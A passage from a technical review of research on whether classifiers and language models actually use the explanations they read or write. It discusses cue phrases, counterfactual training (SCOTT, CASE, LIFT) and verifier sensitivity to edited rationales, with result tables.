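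But random replacement also alters the cue phrase. If "we do not know" is four tokens, all four remain only 0.7⁴ = 24% of the time. A classifier that relied on the phrase would therefore usually become less confident, which is what the training rewards. Masking removes the phrase every time. Neither method trains the classifier to use content rather than cues. This matters less for datasets whose answer choices change with every question, but StrategyQA always has the same two.

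The smoothed target also still gives the correct answer the highest probability, so the classifier learns to answer correctly even without a usable explanation. To test how much it depended on explanations, Wang and colleagues had the generator write them for a different, randomly chosen question paired with the original answer choices. PINTO's accuracy fell by 2.6 points on CommonsenseQA and 1.6 on OpenBookQA, compared with 0.9 and 0.4 after ordinary training. PINTO was therefore more sensitive to the explanations, but it still got about 59% of CommonsenseQA right, roughly the same as the classifier that never read an explanation.

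### Following an explanation to the wrong answer

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SCOTT*, went further and trained a model to change its answer when the explanation changes. The model, a version of T5 with 3 billion parameters, writes an explanation and then an answer. It learns from explanations by GPT-NeoX, which also writes some for wrong answers. If r is the explanation for the correct answer a, and r′ is the one for a wrong answer a′, the loss is:

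L = − log P(r, a | question) − log P(a′ | question, r′)

The second term covers only the answer, so the model doesn't learn to write r′. One question in the data is whether someone with back pain would enjoy picking strawberries. During training, the target could be "no" after one explanation and "yes" after another, so the model can't get both right from the question alone. However, a tag marks each example as factual or counterfactual, so the model could learn to follow the explanation only when the tag is counterfactual and otherwise use the question.

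Wang and colleagues also changed how GPT-NeoX picks words, to make its explanations support their answers better. The generator favours words that are more likely given the intended answer than given a wrong one:

score(word) = log P(word | a) + log [P(word | a) / P(word | a′)]

Raters judged that 63% of these explanations supported the answer, compared with 48% of ordinary ones, though agreement between raters was low (0.26). The rule could also make cue phrases more common, because the formula favors words that the answer makes more likely. When the answer is "no", "not" is probably one of those words.

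On CommonsenseQA, StrategyQA, QASC and the fact-checking dataset CREAK, training on wrong answers made the model more faithful, as measured by LAS, at about the same accuracy. But Wang and colleagues' formula for LAS leaves out the adjustment for leakage, so an explanation could score well just by giving away the answer. When they replaced half the tokens in the model's explanations at random, a model that had learned from human explanations lost as little as 1.1% on CommonsenseQA. Training on wrong answers made the losses larger. Bigger models were more accurate but less faithful, probably because they could answer more questions without an explanation.

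None of this shows that the model uses the reasoning. Many of the explanations end by stating the answer, as in "Thus, someone with back pain would not enjoy picking strawberries," and the model can satisfy the second term of the loss by using only that sentence. In one of GPT-NeoX's ordinary explanations, the premises are that Sam Harris is a Hindu and that Shiva is a Hindu god, but the conclusion is that Harris does not worship Shiva. A model that learns to answer "no" here is following the conclusion even though the premises support the opposite answer. With the truck item, the same training would reward predicting neutral whenever the explanation contains "we do not know", which could strengthen the model's reliance on the cue phrase.

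*The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) separated the effect of conclusions from that of reasoning in language models without SCOTT's training. Garcia gave the models worked solutions to school mathematics problems after introducing errors into the steps, the final answer line or both. The table shows the share of problems the models answered correctly.

| Steps | Final answer line | Qwen 2.5-3B | Qwen3-8B |
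|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong | Correct | 95% | 98.7% |
| Correct | Wrong | 40% | 35.3% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2% | 4.7% |

The final line affected the models' answers far more than the steps did. This effect nearly disappeared in the larger Qwen 2.5-32B, which answered correctly 94% of the time in a similar test with correct steps and a wrong final line. It solved only 30% of the problems from the question alone, so it was evidently using the steps. SCOTT's model has 3 billion parameters, which is closer in size to the models that followed the final line.

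### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Newer methods mostly train language models that write out their reasoning before answering. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CASE*, combined altered training examples with a limit on what the model can read when it answers. Besides ordinary examples, they trained on three altered kinds:

- reasoning for a wrong answer, with that answer as the target
- questions with a misleading hint, such as "An MIT professor believes the answer is" followed by a wrong choice, but with the reasoning and target unchanged
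- reasoning without the question

When the trained model answers, they also block its attention to the question, so it can read only the reasoning and the answer choices. (For true/false questions, they leave part of the question visible.)

They combined four tests of dependence on the reasoning into one score from 0 to 1. CASE scored highest for all 12 combinations of model and dataset, averaging 37% above the best competing method, with about the same accuracy. The table shows how much each part contributed for Llama-3.1-8B on ARC-Easy, a set of science questions. The middle columns give the share of answers that changed after each edit to the reasoning.

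| Version | Accuracy | Dots replace the reasoning | Reasoning for another answer | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 92.2% | 4.2% | 96.2% | 0.165 |
| Training only | 94.6% | 7.8% | 99.4% | 0.217 |
| Blocking only | 93.4% | 61.0% | 96.8% | 0.627 |
| Both | 94.4% | 63.6% | 97.6% | 0.646 |

Blocking accounts for most of the improvement, partly because of how it works. When dots replace the reasoning and the model can't access the question, it has little information left to base an answer on. The same problem made NILE's erasure test uninformative.

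The original model nearly always followed reasoning for a different answer, but it hardly ever changed its answer when the reasoning was missing. It could evidently answer from either the reasoning or the question, so following an explanation to a wrong answer doesn't mean the model needs the explanation.

Blocking direct access to the item could make a classifier that reads one explanation per item rely more on cue phrases. The classifier would be less able to check whether the explanation fits the item, and the cue phrase would be the easiest remaining evidence to use.

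*Answer-Consistent Chain-of-Thought Reinforcement Learning for Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to training against a cue. Its models answer multiple-choice questions about images and videos, and their reasoning often ends with wording like "thus the answer is (C)". Huang and colleagues keep the reasoning, shuffle the choices and ask again. The model gets the highest reward only if it picks the correct choice both times. After the shuffle, C usually stands for a different choice, so copying the letter from the reasoning usually gives the wrong answer.

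On the video benchmark MMVU, 74.6% of answers stayed the same after shuffling, up from 49.8% with an ordinary reward for correct answers. Accuracy rose from 60.8% to 65.6%. On two other video benchmarks, the share that stayed the same remained below 30%. The model could also learn to copy the wording of the chosen answer instead of its letter, which would still work after shuffling.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, reward a model when its reasoning affects its answer and when a second model can work out an answer from the reasoning alone. They delete exact copies of the answer before the second model reads the reasoning. This would remove the word "neutral" from an explanation but leave the cue phrase "we do not know". Rewarding only correct answers had made the reasoning less influential on 19 of 40 tasks.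 The added rewards made the reasoning more influential and made it easier to work out an answer from it, without lowering accuracy.

*LIFT* (Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) uses a method closer to noun/verb replacement. It replaces a step in the reasoning with an irrelevant fact in the same style, lets the model continue, and trains it on continuations that made its original answer less likely. On StrategyQA, replacing a step lowered the log probability of Mistral-7B's answer by an average of 0.07 before training and 0.72 after. A drop of 0.72 roughly halves the probability. Mistral's accuracy on the mathematics dataset GSM8K fell from 50% to 41%, with non-overlapping confidence intervals, although the paper reports no significant loss of accuracy.

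### Matching the test to the training

Testing a classifier with the same edit used in training shows mainly that the training worked. NILE's fall to near chance after a same-label swap is an example. Finding out which shortcuts remain requires a different edit.

| Method | What training changes | Edit that would check it |
|---|---|---|
| NILE | Uses explanations from other items with the same form | Replace the claim with a false one made from the item's own words, keeping the cue phrase |
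| PINTO | Hides explanations or replaces random tokens | Compare a cue edit with noun/verb replacement, measuring changes in probability |
| SCOTT | Uses explanations for wrong answers | Change the conclusion but keep the argument, then do the reverse |
| CASE | Uses reasoning for wrong answers and blocks the question | Make the same two edits as for SCOTT, with the question still blocked |
| Option shuffling | Changes which choice each letter stands for | Change the argument but keep the wording of the chosen answer |
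| LIFT | Replaces a step with an irrelevant fact | Paraphrase the conclusion, then change it while keeping the steps |

To test a classifier trained like SCOTT's, a tester could reuse the neutral explanation for the truck item, in the version that ends "which implies that he is touching it". If the classifier predicted entailment, that would suggest it follows the explanation's conclusion. But the classifier might judge the premise and hypothesis directly, so the tester would also have to hide them or compare the result with a prediction made without the explanation.

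Training could also discourage reliance on the cue phrase. Jiang and colleagues trained an evaluator using a method that rewrites the words that leak a label. The same method could supply examples in which the cue often points to the wrong label while the argument stays the same, so a classifier would lose accuracy by following the cue. The classifier could still ignore the explanations, so the training would also need examples like NILE's, in which the explanation has to fit the item.

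## Language models that read or write explanations without a separate trained classifier

The classifiers in NILE and FLamE were trained on explanations much like those in their tests, so they could have learned that "we do not know" goes with neutral. A general-purpose language model given an explanation in its prompt has had no such training on the dataset, so it has not been trained to use patterns peculiar to that dataset, such as "suggests" and "happened" in e-HANS. It could still use "we do not know", because the ordinary English meaning of "we do not know whether he is touching it" supports neutral.

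### Explanations as input to a prompted model

Zhang and Wu (2026), in *What Do Rationales Communicate?*, tested a model as a *verifier*. It received a question, some evidence, a proposed answer and an explanation, and returned a final answer and a judgment of whether the evidence supported it. They kept the evidence and proposed answer fixed and changed only the explanation. They used 400 questions that each require several facts, with 200 from the MuSiQue dataset and 100 each from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA. A DeepSeek model wrote the answers and explanations and also served as the verifier.

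The researchers made three edited versions of each explanation. A harmless paraphrase changed the wording but kept the facts. An entity swap replaced a name, date, place or similar detail with an incompatible one, for example making Fiorello La Guardia mayor of Chicago instead of New York. An answer conflict made the explanation imply a different answer.

The verifier had to check the explanation against the evidence under one prompt, but only had to judge whether the answer was supported under the other. The table shows how often each edit changed the support judgment.

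| Prompt | Dataset | Paraphrase | Entity swap | Answer conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't mention checking | MuSiQue | 2.5% | 17.5% | 22% |
| Doesn't mention checking | HotpotQA | 0% | 10% | 21% |
| Doesn't mention checking | 2Wiki | 0% | 17% | 14% |
| Asks for checking | MuSiQue | 4% | 41% | 42.5% |
| Asks for checking | HotpotQA | 1% | 34% | 35% |
| Asks for checking | 2Wiki | 2% | 55% | 51% |

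A language model wrote the edits, so people checked samples of them. They judged 42 of 48 corrupted explanations valid. They also judged that 36 of 50 paraphrases strictly kept the meaning and 7 changed it slightly. None of those 43 acceptable paraphrases changed the support judgment, while corrupted versions of the same explanations changed it in 35% to 40% of cases, so bad paraphrases don't explain the difference.

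Zhang and Wu also ran the verifier a second time on the unedited explanations, because hosted models can give different outputs for the same input. Six of the 400 support judgments changed, all on MuSiQue (3% of its items). Paraphrasing changed about as many judgments on MuSiQue as this rerun did.

With the checking prompt, leaving the explanation out changed 14% of judgments on MuSiQue, 3% on HotpotQA and 4% on 2Wiki, far fewer than corrupting it. NILE's Append version likewise lost more accuracy when its explanations came from other items than when they were missing. Leaving the explanation out raised the overall share of supported answers on MuSiQue only from 85.5% to 86.5%, because 15 judgments changed in one direction and 13 in the other.

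### How different this is from FLamE

Replacing most nouns in an explanation flipped only 4.5% of FLamE's predictions on e-SNLI and none on e-HANS. By contrast, a single wrong name changed 10% to 17.5% of the verifier's judgments, even without an instruction to check. This difference is not enough to conclude that prompted models use an explanation's content and fine-tuned classifiers don't.

But a support judgment is a different kind of output from FLamE's label. Scrambling the truck item's explanation leaves the item neutral, so a classifier is right to keep its prediction. If the verifier is judging the answer and explanation together, a false explanation is a good reason to change the judgment. Of 20 corrupted versions that the verifier had rejected, a human annotator who couldn't see its judgments also rejected 19.

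Zhang and Wu tested this on HotpotQA by asking the verifier to judge the answer, the explanation and the whole output separately. After entity swaps, it still labeled 90% of the answers as supported, but it labeled only 12% of the explanations as faithful to the evidence. It accepted 12% of the outputs overall, compared with 66% when it gave the original single judgment. The verifier could evidently detect many errors that didn't change its original judgment, so a low flip rate can depend on which judgments the model is asked to make.

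The final answer is a closer counterpart to FLamE's label. With the checking prompt, entity swaps changed the final answer for 6.5% of items on MuSiQue, 2% on HotpotQA and 15% on 2Wiki. The MuSiQue and HotpotQA rates are about as low as FLamE's. Answer conflicts changed the final answer more often, for 12%, 9% and 30% of items respectively.

These rates may be low because the verifier could copy the proposed answer. When Zhang and Wu removed that answer on HotpotQA, entity swaps changed 13% of final answers and answer conflicts changed 22%. Leaving out the explanation changed 14%, so swapping an entity in the explanation changed answers about as often as removing the explanation.

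Zhang and Wu also tried SciFact, a dataset of scientific claims to label as supported or refuted. Of their tasks, it is the closest to natural language inference. Entity swaps changed 34% of the labels and answer conflicts changed 45%, far more than the edits to FLamE's explanations did. Zhang and Wu attribute the higher rates to the task, because the label is a judgment about support. The rates could also be higher because the verifier was again judging the explanation along with the claim.

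The choice of verifier mattered even more. These are the changes in support judgments on HotpotQA:

| Verifier | Paraphrase | Corrupted explanations |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, main model | 1% | 34–35% |
| Qwen | 0% | 75–77% |
| Claude | 2% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 2–8% |

The corruptions hardly affected DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering. Zhang and Wu suggest that it works out the support from the evidence and discounts the explanation. If so, a model that has not trained on a dataset's explanations may still not use their content. It can answer without relying on them, as Append mostly did.

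None of these edits tests reliance on a cue phrase. The paraphrases kept the facts, and the corruptions usually kept the wording around the changed detail. The results show that the verifiers, except perhaps DeepSeek-R1, don't respond *only* to stock phrasing, but it could still influence them.

### Fine-tuned and prompted readers on the same items

Dhaini and colleagues (2025) found that generated explanations for e-SNLI helped fine-tuned classifiers but hurt prompted language models. They suggested that the explanations conflicted with the language models' own reasoning.

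Their results with human explanations make this doubtful. Human explanations in e-SNLI contain the same kind of reasoning, yet they raised the prompted models' accuracy by about 15 percentage points. A more likely reason is that human explanations point more clearly to the correct label, whereas the generators were told not to hint at it. The prompted models could apparently use this information without training on the dataset. The fine-tuned classifiers gained about twice as much, so they may have learned to use further clues during training, though they also differed from the prompted models in other ways.

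On HealthFC, human explanations lowered the prompted models' accuracy by about 9 points, although they slightly helped the classifiers. Among the generated explanations, only Llama3's helped the prompted models, by 1 to 5 points. The prompt already contained sentences from the evidence that the human explanations summarise, and it is unclear why an accurate summary would hurt. These figures are averages, and the models differed. Llama gained a little, while GPT-4o mini and Qwen 2.5 lost about 10 points each.

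This comparison can't isolate the effect of fine-tuning because the classifiers were BERT and similar small models, while the prompted models were much larger language models with different training. Dhaini and colleagues didn't fine-tune the larger models on explanations, which would have tested this effect directly. The accuracy they measured also can't distinguish a prompted model that read a bad explanation and ignored it from one that never read it.

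### Explanations in worked examples

A prompt can also contain explanations of other items. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) put six worked examples in each prompt, followed by a new item for the model to answer. Each example had an item, an explanation and the correct answer. They tested GPT-4o mini, two Llama models and Mistral-7B on six datasets, including e-SNLI.

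In one test, they kept the six items and answers but replaced each explanation with a random one from the same dataset. The table gives accuracy on e-SNLI, averaged over the four models. Average accuracy was 73.7% with the same examples and no explanations.

| Source of the explanations | Original explanations | Swapped explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 76.2% | 65.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 74.3% | 58.1% |
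| o3-mini | 72.1% | 59.3% |
| The model answering the question | 71.3% | 66.0% |

Swapped explanations were clearly worse than none. The original ones helped little here, and even the human explanations added only 2.5 points. Across all six datasets, swapping lowered accuracy by an average of 3.8 to 10.2 points, depending on who or what wrote the explanations. There were exceptions, such as a sarcasm-detection dataset where swapping the models' own explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 points.

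They also paired items with explanations from a different dataset, so that an e-SNLI item might come with an explanation of a commonsense question. This lowered accuracy on every dataset, by an average of 7.5 points. On e-SNLI, accuracy fell by 11.3 points, compared with 16.2 when they swapped GPT-4o mini's explanations within the dataset.

A completely irrelevant explanation did less damage than one from the right task, possibly because the swap didn't match labels. If the three labels are equally common, about two thirds of the swapped explanations would support a label other than the one in the example. A neutral item could end up with an explanation containing "implies", which contradicts the answer printed after it. An explanation about an unrelated commonsense question doesn't support any of the three labels. This pattern doesn't hold on every dataset, however, and e-SNLI contributed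 only 168 items.

So these swaps, like the random explanations in the 2025 study, changed both the cue phrase and the content. Swapping only within the same label would have kept most of the cues. If accuracy then stayed near its original level, mismatched cues would explain most of the loss from random swapping. If accuracy fell as much as it did with random swapping, the content of the examples would matter.

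Also unlike in FLamE, the explanations in these prompts concern the worked examples, and the models write their own explanation for the new item. Six examples with irrelevant explanations may teach a model to write an equally irrelevant one before it answers. That explanation could then cause the drop in accuracy, even if the model took no label information from the examples' wording.

Individual models also reacted very differently to unswapped explanations, so an average over the four models doesn't describe how any one of them uses an explanation. With randomly chosen e-SNLI examples, o3-mini's explanations lowered Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy from 73.5% to 43.5% but raised GPT-4o mini's from 82.3% to 85.2%.

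### Explanations as training targets

Fine-tuning can also teach a model to write explanations along with its answers. The explanation is then part of the output the model is trained to produce, and researchers can replace it with nonsense to see whether the model still benefits.

Shah, Cogill and colleagues (2025), in *Regularization Through Reasoning*, fine-tuned Mistral-7B to rate conversations for qualities such as how natural they sound. They trained one version on the ratings alone and another on ratings with explanations, using 10,000 conversations from six datasets. On naturalness, the mean squared error of the first version's ratings was 0.016 to 0.019, depending on the test set, and that of the second was 0.011 to 0.014. (Lower is better.)

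They then replaced the explanations with random words. Words drawn from the real explanations, in no particular order, still gave a lower error than training on ratings alone. Ordinary dictionary words helped little and made the ratings slightly worse on some test sets. The real explanations worked best.

A jumble of words contains neither an argument nor a template, so the gain can't have come from reasoning. Shah and colleagues suggest that the extra words act as *regularization*, which keeps the model from fitting its training ratings too closely. But dictionary words didn't work as well, so the vocabulary of the real explanations seems to matter, perhaps because words such as "repetitive" direct the model to relevant features of a conversation. Shah and colleagues also report that words taken from explanations for the same rating worked better than words taken from all explanations. The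 words' association with a label, which cue phrases also have, may therefore help during training.

In *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on 18 tasks, with and without explanations before the answers. Explanations raised accuracy by more than 40 points on each of four mathematics datasets, but lowered it on 11 of the 18 tasks. For three tasks on which explanations did not help, the researchers replaced each explanation with a row of meaningless "think" tokens, matching the average explanation in length. The three tasks were to judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, whether two questions are equivalent, and which noun fits a gap in a sentence.

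Training with the blanks gave about the same accuracy as training on answers alone. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the harm came from the meaning of the explanations, not from their length or the extra computation. Another possibility is that the blanks were easier to produce. A model that writes a real explanation can make an error and then follow it, which can't happen with a row of identical tokens.

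Their error analysis supports this second reading. They collected 100 items that the model trained with explanations got wrong and the other model got right. In 57 the written explanation was illogical, in 18 it was off topic, and in 23 it merely repeated the problem. Only 2 had an answer that didn't fit the explanation.

The two experiments don't really conflict. Blank tokens and dictionary words are both unrelated to the task, and neither helped much. Shah and colleagues' models improved reliably only with words from real explanations. The tasks and measures are too different for a closer comparison, since one study measured rating errors and the other measured accuracy.

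However, neither result can show what a model relies on at test time. FLamE's tests changed only the classifier's input, whereas here the researchers trained a different model on each kind of explanation and compared the models' results on ordinary test items. Random words could improve training even if the trained model ignored the words it wrote. A model trained on real explanations might also depend heavily on their arguments without becoming more accurate.

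Testing the finished model would require editing its explanation before it answers. Zhu and colleagues did something close to this. They cut explanations off at different points and had the model answer 100 times from each. In the example they plot, the probability of the final answer fluctuated and then rose sharply at one point. Such a jump could come from a decisive step in the argument or just from a phrase that announces the conclusion. Rewording the text at that point without changing its claim would help show which it was.

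### Model, task or kind of edit

Zhang and Wu's results allow comparisons that change one factor at a time. On HotpotQA with the checking prompt, replacing a paraphrase with an entity swap raised the share of changed judgments from 1% to 34%. Removing the instruction to check lowered the share for entity swaps to 10%. With the instruction kept, the share for corrupted explanations ranged from 2% to 77% across models. Each of these differences is larger than the gap between FLamE's 4.5% on e-SNLI and the 10% to 17.5% for entity swaps without the checking prompt, so that gap is poor evidence that fine-tuning made FLamE insensitive to content.

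The type of edit probably explains much of the difference. Noun/verb replacement might produce a statement that a sailor can lean over a violin, which is irrelevant to the truck item but doesn't contradict it. An entity swap, such as naming the wrong mayor, produces a statement that conflicts with evidence in the same prompt. Even a model that relied on content might therefore be affected by the entity swap but not by the noun/verb replacement.

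The task also matters, though its effect is harder to separate from that of the output the researchers measured. Entity swaps changed few final answers on HotpotQA but a third of the labels on SciFact, where the label is a judgment about support. Natural language inference labels are similar judgments, so one might have expected FLamE to be more sensitive than it was. This is some reason to think that FLamE's training or design also played a part.

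A fair comparison would test the same language model before and after fine-tuning it on e-SNLI's explanations. In each test, the model would receive the truck item and an explanation for each label, and predict the label before and after a same-label swap, a noun/verb replacement and a cue edit. If changing "we do not know" flipped many more predictions after fine-tuning than before, while changing the content flipped no more, the model would have learned from the dataset to rely on the cue phrase.
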